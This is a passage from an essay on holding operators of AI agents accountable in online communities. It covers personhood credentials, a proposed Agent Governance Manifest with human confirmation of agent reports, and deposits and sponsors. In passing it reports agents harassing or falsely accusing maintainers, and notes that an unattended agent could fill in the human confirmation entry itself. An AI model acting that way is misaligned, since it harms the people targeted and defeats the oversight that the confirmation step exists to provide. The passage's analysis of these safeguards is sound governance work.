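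The credential doesn't prove that Nora writes her own posts. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified account to an AI, and they expect people to start doing this as a business if a site lets one person verify any number of accounts. Periodic checks that the original holder still has the credential would help, but they wouldn't catch Nora if she passed a check and then gave the account back to her agent.

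The credential also doesn't make anyone answer questions. If Nora's agent insults another member and she ignores the complaint, the forum can keep her out but can't find her. Much of the burden falls on people who lack the necessary documents or don't trust any of the issuers, because they may lose access without having done anything wrong.

### Rules that an agent can read

In July 2026 Gao and colleagues proposed the Agent Governance Manifest, a set of rules that a project would store alongside its code, both as ordinary text for people and as a structured file for programs. The manifest assigns a risk level to each part of the project, lists the evidence that a change at each level needs, and states when a person must confirm that evidence. In the prototype, changes to documentation are low risk, while changes to login code are critical.

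An agent could find the manifest through a pointer in the project's AGENTS.md file. It would check the files it had changed against the risk levels, then draft a report on the change, the tests it had run and any evidence still missing. It should then stop and let the contributor check and confirm the report. A maintainer would check the submission against the same rules before deciding whether to accept it.

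The researchers have tested the manifest only in controlled exercises, not in a working project. In one exercise, 15 people reviewed sample changes with the help of AI. Their risk ratings matched the project's own in 37 of 38 reviews when they had reports based on the manifest, but in only 15 of 37 with ordinary materials. The difference is less impressive than it sounds because the reports supplied information about the risk level that the other reviewers had to guess. In the second exercise, another 15 people and their agents prepared 45 reports. All 45 gave the correct risk level and review status, and 41 met every formatting requirement.

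The manifest would help contributors who want to follow the rules, though it would require some paperwork from them and some work from the maintainers who write the rules. It would do little to expose an absent operator. The human confirmation is an entry in a report that the agent drafts, so an unattended agent could fill it in. Even in the exercise, some agents reminded people to confirm the report, while others treated it as finished in one step. Gao and colleagues accept that a project worried about false declarations would also need identity checks or digital signatures.

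### What a community needs to know

Making every member of a community register under a legal name would expose many people to catch a few. Someone who edits articles about a government that jails its critics has a reason to use a pseudonym. So does a maintainer who doesn't want an agent to look them up, as one did with Shambaugh. Adler and colleagues worry that institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts will demand identification that links people's legal names to everything they do online.

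A community usually needs only someone who will reply, can stop the agent and has something to lose, and a pseudonymous member can meet all three conditions. Lena, the maintainer whom an agent falsely accused of faking tests, might also need a legal name, because it would be hard to collect damages from someone she knows only by a username.

As a compromise, the platform could keep the operator's name confidential and release it only under a court order. But a government that controls its courts could use the same procedure to identify a critic. Adler and colleagues' credential avoids this danger because not even the issuer can trace how somebody uses it, but for the same reason it couldn't help Lena identify the operator. No technical design can fully protect both Lena and the critic, so a community has to decide which risk it would rather accept.

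It seems fair to ask more of people who run agents than of people who post for themselves. Nobody has to run an agent, and an agent lets one person do far more than they could alone. For most code and comments, a link to an account where the operator replies should be enough. Requiring the operator's legal name, held in confidence, is easier to justify if the agent could do serious damage, for example by changing software that millions of people use.

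### Reputation, deposits and sponsors

Suppose a contributor known only as Kestrel has done six years of good work for a project and wants to run an agent there. If the project links the agent to Kestrel's account and treats its conduct as Kestrel's own, Kestrel has a strong reason to supervise it. That may protect the project better than knowing the legal name of a stranger on another continent. But a newcomer has no such record to lose, and damage to Kestrel's reputation wouldn't compensate anyone the agent harmed.

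A newcomer could instead leave a deposit. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real security flaw, and an operator's agent submits 50 reports, one of which is right. Without deposits, the operator gains $500. If the operator forfeits a $20 deposit for each false report, the other 49 cost $980 and the operator loses $480 overall. A careful researcher who submits five reports and is right about four still earns $1,980.

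But a twenty-dollar deposit is trivial to some people and a day's wages to others, and maintainers would have to settle arguments about money. A card payment may also reveal the operator's identity to the payment company. Adler and colleagues include paid subscriptions and credit card checks among defences that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or compromise their privacy. A deposit could discourage a flood of careless reports, but one large enough to compensate Lena would keep out almost everyone.

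A sponsor would be an established member who agrees to answer for a newcomer's agent if its operator doesn't. Kestrel could do this without revealing either person's name. LLVM's exception for the Bazel bot is similar, because the reviewers accepted responsibility for what it submits. An ordinary vouch lets somebody in without necessarily committing the person who vouched to anything, but a project could add a penalty, such as losing the right to vouch for others.

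The sponsor would also need the power to suspend the agent. Otherwise Kestrel would be in the position Elish warned about, taking the blame for a system that Kestrel couldn't control. Sponsorship would still favour people who already have friends in the project, but a capable stranger without a sponsor could contribute by reading the agent's work and submitting it themselves.
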